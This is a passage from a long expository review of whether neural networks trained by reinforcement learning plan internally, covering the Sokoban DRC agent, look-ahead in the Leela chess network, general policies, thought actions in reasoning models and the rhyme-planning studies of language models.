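This explanation would be less plausible in a richer task. If the transition probabilities also changed between episodes, an agent would need habits for more combinations, and with enough of them, computing the choice would be more efficient than relying on habits. But behaviour alone can't establish when a network has made that switch. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* illustrates that the model-based pattern of behaviour isn't closely tied to a particular algorithm. Its simulations use recurrent networks with no built-in division between model-based and model-free learning,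 and disabling one network shifts behaviour away from the model-based pattern.

### Learning when to imagine a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a recurrent network an explicit way to plan. Their agent has to find a goal in a maze and then return to it from different starting points. At each moment it can either move or imagine a route, called a rollout. It samples a series of actions from its own policy, uses a learned model to predict where they lead, and receives the result as a new input. Each rollout uses up some of the agent's limited time, so it has to learn when imagining is worthwhile.

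The network did learn this, and its use of rollouts helped explain why people take longer to think in some situations than in others. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to start along that path, even though its weights stayed fixed throughout. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* compares this kind of system to Dyna, except that in this system imagined experience changes the network's activity instead of its weights.

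Jensen and colleagues' agent meets the definitions of planning that require an explicit model, and researchers can read each rollout as a candidate plan. When the DRC agent paces, it also spends time on computation before acting, but its designers gave it neither a model to query nor an action for starting a rollout. Jensen and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can teach a network when to use a planning procedure, but not that training would produce the procedure itself, since the researchers supplied it.

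### Walls that appear and disappear

The DRC agent faces a new layout in every level, but the walls normally stay fixed within a level. In five handcrafted levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall square after the agent's first step, on the obvious route from a box to a target. In all five, the decoded plan changed over the next few steps to a route around the new wall. In one level, the agent had planned to push a box straight down, and afterwards planned to push it left, down and then right.

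Bush and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing a wall to open a shorter route. The agent's plan switched to it in only three of five levels. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

The network's backtracking may explain this. A new wall on the planned path would trigger backtracking, but removing a wall only removes a negative signal elsewhere, while the old route still connects the box to the target and suppresses alternative routes. The timing of the changes fits this explanation, though with so few levels it could be chance. The wall disappeared after the first or second step in the three successes, and after the second or third in the two failures, when the old route had had longer to form.

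Both experiments used levels chosen as examples, so they provide no success rates. Missing a shortcut is also less serious than running into a wall, since the longer route still solves the level.

Adapting to a new wall in Sokoban resembles transition revaluation but is easier, because the DRC agent sees the wall at every step, while people in the picture experiment had to remember the change when they made their choice. A network without memory would handle the change too, because it would process the altered board like any other. The experiment does test whether the DRC agent can discard a plan carried over from earlier steps, and in these levels it could.

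A closer equivalent would hide the change from the agent. Researchers could make a wall invisible, let the agent discover it when a push fails, and see whether its later plans avoid that square. Training never rewarded the agent for remembering invisible walls, so it might well keep trying the same push.

Adapting to new rules would be even harder. If boxes slid until they hit something, the plan extension kernels would draw the wrong paths, because their weights encode a movement of one square per push. Similarly, the successor representation stores the effects of the old transitions, and correcting them takes further learning. Wang and colleagues' network could adapt to new rewards with fixed weights only because its training included such changes, but the DRC agent was never trained on changes of rules.

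### More boxes and larger boards

The agent copes better with changes that don't change the local rules. Bush and colleagues decoded routes connecting boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes, as well as in levels without a player. One would expect this if the network applies the same path-building weights at every square.

Board size tests the same idea. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent with its simplified readout on a collection of levels from outside Boxoban, allowing 1,000 steps for large levels:

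| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. This is impressive for a network trained on only one board size, although it failed most of the large levels. It also failed more than half of the small ones, so size can't be the only difficulty. The simplified readout matched the original network's action only 77.9% of the time on medium levels, which must account for some of the failures.

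On very long paths, the network fails because path activations fade. Taufeeque and colleagues countered this in *Path Channels* by scaling up the recurrent weights. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, a network that passes on 80% of the activation from each square to the next has only about 4% left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the rate to 96%, which leaves about 54%. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows instead of fading, and small errors can grow with it.

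The real network behaved roughly this way. With a factor of 1.2, it solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 squares instead of 15×15, as well as the 40×40 backtracking level. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

The researchers adjusted the agent to handle the large boards, so it did not adapt by itself. But the experiment helps explain why it originally failed on them. If the network had memorised routes of the lengths it met in training, stronger weights would not have given it longer ones. A single multiplication was enough, which suggests that the procedure for extending paths is general and that the signal was too weak.

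### A devaluation test for the Sokoban agent

No one has given the DRC agent a devaluation test, and the ordinary form of the test wouldn't work on the trained agent. In that form, a rat eats the pellets, falls ill and learns that they have become bad. The copy of the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained receives only the image of the board, which contains no information about rewards. If researchers changed the reward for a target from 1 to −1 after training, the agent would receive the same images, compute the same activations and make the same moves. Further training with the new reward would change its behaviour, but only through the trial and error that the test is meant to exclude.

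Erasing a target from the image after the agent has formed a plan would come closer to devaluation. But the agent could see the change, so this would still be more like the wall experiments. It would show whether the agent abandons a path when its target disappears, but not whether it can use new information about the value of something that is still there.

A proper test needs a network that has learned that rewards can vary. One could train a DRC agent that receives its latest reward as an input, as Wang and colleagues' network did, on levels with red and blue targets whose values change between episodes. The test would then follow the rat experiment:

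1. The agent starts a level and forms a plan to push a box to a blue target.
2. The researchers move it to a small separate room, where it pushes a box onto a blue target and receives a penalty.
3. They return it to the original level, stop showing it rewards, and give it several thinking steps.
4. They decode its plan before it moves.

If the blue target is devalued, a goal-directed agent should drop its route to that target before making another push. As a control, researchers could devalue a colour that does not appear in the level, which should not change the plan.

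Akam and colleagues' objection would also apply here, because an agent could learn the habit "avoid blue after a penalty for blue". The task should make such habits less useful by having the best choice depend on both a target's value and the length of the route to it. Suppose the agent has time to reach only one target, each step reduces the return by 0.1, and there is no discounting. A blue target worth 3 at a distance of ten steps gives a return of 2, and a red target worth 2 at a distance of three steps gives 1.7. If the blue target's value falls to 2.5, its return falls to 1.5, and the agent should switch to red even though blue is still worth more. This would probably be difficult for the existing DRC agent even if it could learn the new values, because its path activations don't encode the length of a route.

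## Fixed-depth networks and policies that act well without planning

The DRC agent can carry an unfinished plan from one tick to the next and use extra ticks to improve it. Many strong game-playing networks can't do this. They pass the position through a fixed number of layers once, output a move, and start from scratch on the next turn. Such a network might still plan a little within a single pass, with each layer continuing the work of the one before. Or it might have learned which moves a planner would choose, without doing any planning.

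### Training a policy on the results of search

AlphaZero runs a tree search before every move, and its policy network suggests which moves the search should explore. Training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's results. If the search tries move $a$ from position $s$ a total of $N(a)$ times, the target $p(a)$ and the training loss $L$ are

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}, \qquad L = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

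If the search tries three moves 560, 200 and 40 times, their training targets are their shares of the total, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the network gave these moves probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, training raises the first and lowers the other two. After many such corrections, one pass through the network approximates the probabilities that hundreds of simulations would have produced, which is called amortised planning.

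*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero trains its policy this way. It also mentions a chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 on evaluations from Stockfish, another engine that searches. The transformer itself plays without search.

None of these networks was trained model-free, because their training targets came from search programs that knew the exact rules of chess. Any look-ahead inside them shows that a fixed-depth network can learn to look ahead, but not that it would learn this from reward alone.

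The loss depends only on the network's output, so a network could match the targets either by working through the consequences of a move or by recognising the kind of position in which the search usually prefers that move.

### Look-ahead in the Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a transformer that takes the 64 squares of the board as input and moves information between them using components called attention heads. Without any search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

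Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, which is the third move when each player's turn counts as one.

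They used activation patching to find where the network stores the information it needs. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations at a single square and layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. To target look-ahead, they chose alterations that strongly affected the full network but hardly affected the weaker one.

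In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, comparable to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect on each board from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares. Setting the entry for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all 4,095 other entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

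Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move brings a rook to a square, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues cut the connections leading out of that square in the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

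They also trained a probe to find the square where the third move ends, given the square where the first move ends. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The experiment on knight, bishop and rook heads is the most relevant to planning, because it concerns the consequences of a future move. The probe could also succeed on a network that had memorised a common combination and marked the square where the rook will land. The puzzles also favour look-ahead. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions.

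Probes have also found future moves in a very different chess model. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator trained to draw only its own next move. A probe on its activations located the player's move after that with an average precision of 47.1%, compared with 41.4% for the best baseline. The difference is modest, and a probe can't show that the model uses the information.

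### Representing a move and comparing alternatives

An agent can represent its next few moves without considering any others. Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares that line with others, a comparison they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such comparisons in the same network. About 600 of some 4 million puzzles met its strict conditions. In these, the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and strongly favoured one continuation after each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

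This shows that a later move in each line affects the network's choice, but the network might not compare the lines before the output. The output probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the rest. If the only two moves each have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. If one score falls to 1, the other move's probability rises to 73%, although its own score hasn't changed.

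Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that the computations for different moves are largely separate. They split the activations of a newer Leela network into simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, and about three in positions where the network clearly preferred one move. Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move much more than features for the competing move.

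The network therefore seems to score its candidate moves in parallel and choose between them at the end. This could count as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, provided that the scores evaluate predicted outcomes. One of Lin and colleagues' examples gives reason to doubt that they do. White can give checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which seems irrelevant to the checkmate, the queen move's probability rose to 91.7%. A program that used the rules to search one move ahead would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

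Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. He acknowledges that his results can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the network finds a move and drops it

Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy network's output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

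Signs of look-ahead also appear in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Cutting the connection between the squares of the third and first moves again made the correct move less likely.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its late layers bias it toward safe play. When they adjusted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

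Two further measurements show how the policy differs from a planner:

- The researchers ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. A policy that reproduced the search perfectly would have solved nearly all of them.
- The network also estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave White or Black, whoever was to move, a better chance after the correct move than after the move it actually chose. Using the rules to look one move ahead and comparing these two estimates would have corrected most of the mistakes.

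Good average play can hide this difference, because safe moves are usually sensible and the policy usually agrees with the search. Positions where the usually sensible moves fail are therefore a good test of whether a policy has learned only the results of planning. But a policy that fails the test may still look ahead. In the forgotten puzzles, the network looks ahead, which makes the correct move more likely, but other learned preferences outweigh this effect.

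### A ResNet that plays Sokoban

The ResNet that Guez and colleagues compared with the DRC agent is more relevant to model-free planning. It has a fixed number of layers and no memory, and it learned Sokoban from reward without imitating a search. Both groups that studied the DRC agent also examined their own ResNets.

Bush and colleagues present their results as evidence that a ResNet agent plans. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude only that their ResNet represents a plan that improves from layer to layer. Their network solved 59.9% of a sample of 1,000 medium levels, and they consider it worse than DRC(3,3) at constructing correct plans.

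A ResNet can't show the pacing or the benefit from thinking steps that Taufeeque and colleagues also found in the DRC agent. It computes everything afresh at each step, so seeing the same board again produces the same activations. It therefore can't improve a plan over time, but it might still do some planning within each pass.

The improvement across layers is compatible with planning but doesn't establish it. In almost any deep network, later layers predict the output better because they are closer to it. A stronger test would add a false obstacle to the activations in a middle layer and check whether later layers represent a route around it. If they did, they would be responding to a predicted problem and not just making a fixed answer easier to read. For now, there is better evidence that the ResNet represents its future moves than that it evaluates alternatives.

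### Strict and loose senses of planning

People who disagree about whether such networks can plan often mean different things by "plan". In a strict sense, a planner can improve its decision by running more simulations before it acts, without further training. A chess player does this by thinking longer about a move. The Go program AlphaGo would not plan in this sense without its tree search, because its policy network gives the same answer no matter how long it is given. An even stricter definition requires the improvement to last, so that the agent does better the next time it encounters the same position.

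Under a loose definition, a network plans if it runs something like a simulation during a single pass and the result helps determine the action. Sceptics reply that a network with only a handful of layers can perform very few successive steps. But even a small search can provide much of the benefit of a large one, and designers can add layers or run the same layers repeatedly.

Suppose the left door in the two-door corridor is locked, the agent is on square 3, and a network has two layers, each of which performs one round of value iteration as in the earlier example. The first layer gives square 5 a value of 1, and the second uses that result to give square 4 a value of 0.9. The output stage compares the values of the squares next to square 3, which are 0.9 on the right and 0 on the left, and selects the move to the right.

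This network plans in the loose sense because its layers compute the results of successive moves, and changing the value of square 5 after the first layer could change the action. It doesn't meet the strict definition because it always stops after two rounds. If the corridor were one square longer on the right, both neighbours of square 3 would still have a value of zero, and the network could only choose between them arbitrarily.

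If the second layer runs once more, square 4 in the longer corridor gets a value of 0.81 and the network moves right. If the network can repeat the layer as many times as it needs, it also plans in the strict sense. But in the original corridor, its first two rounds would be the same computation that the fixed network does, and it would be odd to call that computation planning only when a third round was available.

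The loose sense is therefore the better guide to whether a particular decision involved planning, and it is close to Bush and colleagues' definition. The strict sense describes a further ability. The DRC agent has this ability to some extent because it reuses the same layers at every tick. Each layer in Leela's network has its own weights, so running a layer again would not necessarily continue the computation.

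Even in the loose sense, a network plans only if its intermediate results represent what would happen after the moves. A network that used two layers to recognise the lock and then output "right", without working out any consequences, would not qualify. The intermediate results don't have to follow the order of play, with one layer for each move. Cruz found that the attention head in Leela's twelfth layer can carry information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square.

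### Solving every problem without search

Some problems that seem to require planning have simple rules that always solve them. In classical AI, a domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions. A general policy solves every solvable problem in a domain without search.

Blocksworld is a standard example. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into specified towers, moving one block at a time. Suppose the goal specifies the position of every block. Call a block misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where it should be. The following policy always works:

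1. If a misplaced block is on top of a stack, move it to the table.
2. If all the misplaced blocks are on the table, move one of them onto a correctly placed block where it belongs.

Let $m$ be the number of misplaced blocks and $k$ the number of those not on the table. Every move reduces $V = m + k$ by at least 1, so the policy reaches the goal within $V$ moves. With 488 blocks, reaching the goal could take more than 900 moves, but the policy can choose each move without computing any later ones.

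Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, state that a policy solves every problem in a class if it always moves to a state with a lower $V$ and $V$ is zero only at the goal. They used actor-critic learning, the same general method that trained the DRC agent, to learn general policies for several domains. These policies generalized almost as well as those other researchers had found by exact combinatorial methods.

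Ståhlberg and colleagues' policies score the states that each possible action would lead to, so they need a transition function to generate those states. Sutton and Barto might count this as one-step planning, which they call almost degenerate, but the policies don't search through longer sequences of actions.

Aichmüller and colleagues trained a network on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks, and it then solved problems with 488 blocks without search. Its training used search and a known model, so this is another case of amortised planning.

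Success on a planning benchmark therefore does not show that an agent plans, even when the solutions are long and the problems are much larger than those in training. General policies can also do well without finding the best solution. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that no general policy is optimal in Blocksworld, because finding the shortest solutions is intractable.

### Why Sokoban resists a compact policy

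Aichmüller and colleagues say that no perfect general policy exists for intractable domains like Sokoban. If a policy chose each move quickly and always solved a level in a number of moves that grew only moderately with the level's size, following it would be a fast way to solve such levels, and computer scientists don't expect one to exist. Researchers therefore usually try to learn a heuristic that speeds up search in Sokoban, rather than a policy that replaces search.

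A single push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, whereas an agent in Blocksworld can undo any mistake by moving blocks back to the table. Whether a push is safe may depend on a box on the other side of the board and on the order in which the agent moves the other boxes, so a simple local rule is likely to fail.

However, the complexity argument doesn't rule out a very good policy for 10×10 boards with four boxes, since such a policy need not solve every level. Guez and colleagues' ResNet solved nearly all the unfiltered test levels, and Aichmüller and colleagues report that their trained networks can solve new Sokoban levels without search. Because Sokoban is hard, the DRC agent is less likely to rely on a simple rule like the one for Blocksworld, but a high solve rate on small boards could come from a large collection of learned habits.

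## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in one pass. But it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input to later passes, so it can write down intermediate results and build on them. Reasoning models are language models trained to make use of this. Before answering, they write out attempts at a problem, check them, and often go back to try something else.

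The last stage of training for these language models is model-free and doesn't involve fitting a transition model or running a search. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, describe how Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model from 2025. The model writes its reasoning between two special markers, and a program checks only the answer outside them. The model earns rewards for correct answers and for using the markers properly. Policy-gradient updates, the same general kind that trained the Sokoban agent, then make rewarded outputs more likely.

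Suppose such a model has to make 17 from 2, 5 and 7, using each once. It might write that 5 + 7 = 12 and 2 × 12 = 24, which is too large, and then that 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 + 7 = 17. Taken at face value, this text contains two candidate plans, a prediction of each one's result, and a choice between them. It would meet both Bush and colleagues' definition of planning and Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search, and a reader can see the alternatives without using a probe. But a plan has to influence what the agent does, and a model could write the same text after reaching its answer in some other way.

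### Thought actions

Writing a reasoning token earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent, so it isn't obvious why training on reward should encourage it. To study this, Hanna and Corrado extended the Markov decision process to a thought MDP:

$$\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, p_{\mathcal{T}} \rangle$$

The first five components are the usual states, actions, transition model, rewards and discount factor. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of thought states, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of thought actions, and $p_{\mathcal{T}}$ gives the next thought state. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action, which leaves the thought state $\tau$ unchanged, or a thought action, which leaves the environment unchanged and gives no reward. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and a thought action adds a token to it.

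Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can always reach a positive one. If every reward were negative, an agent could gain by thinking forever to put off the next penalty.

An optimal policy provably never takes a thought action under these assumptions. If it took $k$ thought actions in state $s$ before acting from thought state $\tilde\tau$, its value would be $\gamma^k v(s,\tilde\tau)$. It could do better by taking the same ordinary action immediately, which would avoid the delay.

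Thinking can still emerge because learning starts from an imperfect policy. In policy iteration, each round evaluates the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action that looks best if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. Take the corridor with the locked left door and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the agent's initial policy always goes left in thought state 0 and always goes right in thought state 1. On square 3, in thought state 0, it has these options:

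| Option | Value in the first round | Value once squares 4 and 5 have improved |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0 | 0.59 |
| Move right | 0 | 0.81 |
| Switch to thought state 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Moving right from square 3 is worth nothing at first because the old policy would turn back on the next square. Switching thought states is worth $0.9 \times 0.81$, so the agent learns to think and then walk to the exit. In later rounds, it learns to go right from squares 5 and 4 without thinking. Moving right from square 3 is then worth 0.81, so the agent stops switching thought states first.

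Hanna and Corrado's example, a row of ten states, shows the same pattern. After one round, the policy thinks first. After four rounds, it goes straight to the goal from nearby states but still thinks first in distant ones, and after ten it no longer thinks.

Their main theorem says what has to be true when a round of improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$:

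$$v_\pi(s,\tau) < \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') < v_\pi(s,\tau')$$

Training selects a thought only if the existing policy already does better from the new thought state, by enough to make up for the delay. The initial policy must therefore already contain the better behaviour. If both thought states in the corridor had led left, switching between them would have gained nothing, and training would not have selected it. The same condition determines when to stop thinking, since another thought is worthwhile only while the improvement outweighs the delay.

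Hanna and Corrado compare thought actions to decision-time planning because both improve the decision in the agent's current state. However, their framework contains no prediction or search, and in the corridor example, a thought only switches the agent from one habit to another. Their theorem explains why training might favour some internal activity before acting, which could be planning, recall or a cue.

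The proof about optimal policies also may not apply to real networks, because it assumes that a policy can assign the right action to every state at once. A network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute a long sum in one pass, and in that case there is no reason to expect further training to eliminate the thinking.

### Partial sums and letters

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the theorem's condition by having eleven of them add five four-digit numbers. When asked for the total directly, the models were right between 0% and 7.2% of the time. When the prompt also contained the running totals, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 96.1%.

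The researchers wrote the correct running totals into the prompt, so the models only had to add the last number. The experiment shows that a good thought state raises the expected reward, as the theorem requires, but it does not measure how often a model would reach that state unaided.

In their other experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained an agent to think. The agent could move on a 5×5 grid or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a transformer to imitate a wanderer that output A before heading to the lower right corner and B before heading to the upper left. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the transformer a new task, marked C, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left.

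The pretrained agent learned the task much faster when it could output letters than when it couldn't. Agents without pretraining never learned it, with or without letters. The pretrained agent with letters output A, walked to the lower right, output B, and walked to the upper left. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and settled at about 15%, or roughly two per route.

This agent breaks a task into parts and uses a thought to start each part, but it never compares two routes. It resembles the recall network in the corridor, except that it has learned to choose what to recall.

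### Giving a model-free learner a model

In Chung, Anokhin and Krueger's *Thinker* (2023), thought actions involve prediction. The researchers gave an agent a learned model of its environment and trained it, with an ordinary actor-critic method, to decide how to use the model. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each one it chooses an action, receives the predicted result, and decides whether to continue from there or return to the present state. It has to return after five actions in a row, because the model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead. Imagined steps earn no reward, so they help the agent only by improving its real moves.

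For each imagined path, the agent also receives an estimate of the return:

$$g = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat r_n + \gamma^{n+1} \hat v_n$$

The model predicts the rewards $\hat r$ along the path and the value $\hat v_n$ at its end. The agent receives the average and the highest return for each possible first action, and how often it has tried that action.

On Sokoban, the Thinker agent solved 94.5% of levels within 50 million frames, while the same learning method without the model solved 56.7%. The DRC agent solved 93% in its original paper. Comparing agents by frames makes Thinker look more efficient than it is, because each real step requires 20 steps of computation, in addition to training the model.

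The agent learned part of its search method itself. It chose real moves using both the returns and the number of visits, and it learned to abandon an imagined path as soon as a box got stuck. A version with nine imagined steps per move did as well as one with 19. By comparison, Chung and colleagues say that Monte Carlo tree search needs 2,000 simulations to perform well in Sokoban.

Thinker meets even the definitions of planning that require an explicit model, but reinforcement learning relied heavily on components the researchers had supplied to discover its search strategy. The agent failed to learn to plan when they removed both its memory and the summaries of earlier paths. It also failed when it had memory but neither the summaries nor the policy and value estimates that guide the search.

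### What pretraining has already supplied

A reasoning model has no separate built-in model of the environment, but unlike the Sokoban agent, it doesn't start reinforcement learning from random weights. It has already learned to predict the next token in a vast amount of text written by people. Much of this text describes the results of actions, such as what happens when someone pushes a box against a wall. A language model can therefore often predict consequences when asked, and it then works somewhat like a transition model that a planner can query. The text also contains worked solutions with false starts and corrections.

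"Model-free" describes only the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. In written mathematics the transition model is trivial anyway, since the next state is the old text plus one token. The model still has to predict whether an approach will lead to a correct answer, and it learned something about that in pretraining too.

This makes it harder to tell whether reinforcement learning creates search or strengthens what was already there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) showing that base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, already backtrack and check their work. Most other evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$,

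$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training only made such successes more frequent, the trained model would do better than the base model on a single attempt but would have no advantage when both were given many attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025), according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that base models catch up with their trained versions when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, is large. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model initially got wrong but got right after training. The base model solved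 all 29 within 64 attempts.

The same paper also supports the other side, because longer training modestly improved reasoning, though it improved formatting much more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Reinforcement learning seems to select among existing solutions on problems the base model already solves, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of that model's ability.

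The number of attempts used to decide whether a base model could already solve a problem is partly arbitrary. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) credits training with new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. This excludes cases where the base model ran out of time, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time would still miss all eight about 66% of the time. But with enough attempts, a model will eventually produce almost any text by luck.

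Small gains in reliability can also add up to something that looks like a new ability. Suppose a solution requires ten correct decisions in a row. A model that makes each one correctly half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model will succeed about 60% of the time, even though it could already make each decision before training.

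The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the search that language models write out in text, as one would expect from Hanna and Corrado's theorem. The Sokoban agent is better evidence that model-free training can create a planning procedure, because it had no text to learn from and its mechanism for choosing between routes appeared during training.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

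A language model might also plan internally, without writing the plan down. The best-known evidence comes from a study of rhyming couplets by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes in detail. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

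When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for a different word, the line's ending changed only if they did so at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding such a feature made the line end with the new word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of its plans.

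A language model hasn't necessarily planned a word just because researchers can detect it before the model writes it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026; a different Hanna) counts a representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that fits it (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" even without that representation, so this involves no backward planning.

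They tested both conditions on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" would follow. Only the largest model did this reliably. Turning off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely.

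The models planned much less in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the model had also planned backward, preparing for the new rhyme earlier in the line, they removed the last word from the changed line and from the original line. The steered model completed both with the new rhyme about equally often, so the changed line did not prepare for that rhyme any better than the original did. They found backward planning mainly in short phrases such as "in the night".

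Jacopin tried to find the planned rhyme in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end was unaffected. Since the features might have been the wrong ones, he also replaced the network's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The next line rhymed with the other poem in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the change, a difference too small to rule out chance.

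He treats this as a limit on the original result, not a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Together with Hanna and Ameisen's results, this finding suggests that planning a whole line ahead needs a larger model, or at least a different one.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin examines a more limited kind of commitment, in which a network settles on an output in its early layers and no later layer corrects it. He first reported that small models choose a rhyme at the same place as Claude. In a corrected version, he explains that the effective place is the last token before the rhyme, so the models may choose the word only when they have to write it. Rhyme words also appear in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and then fade. Jacopin calls this search, but their appearance doesn't show that the network evaluates where each word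 would lead.

The evidence shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can hold a goal in advance and write towards it, and "rabbit" and "habit" may be two candidates for that goal. But here too, nobody has shown search, which would require the model to predict the line each word would need and choose the word with the better line.

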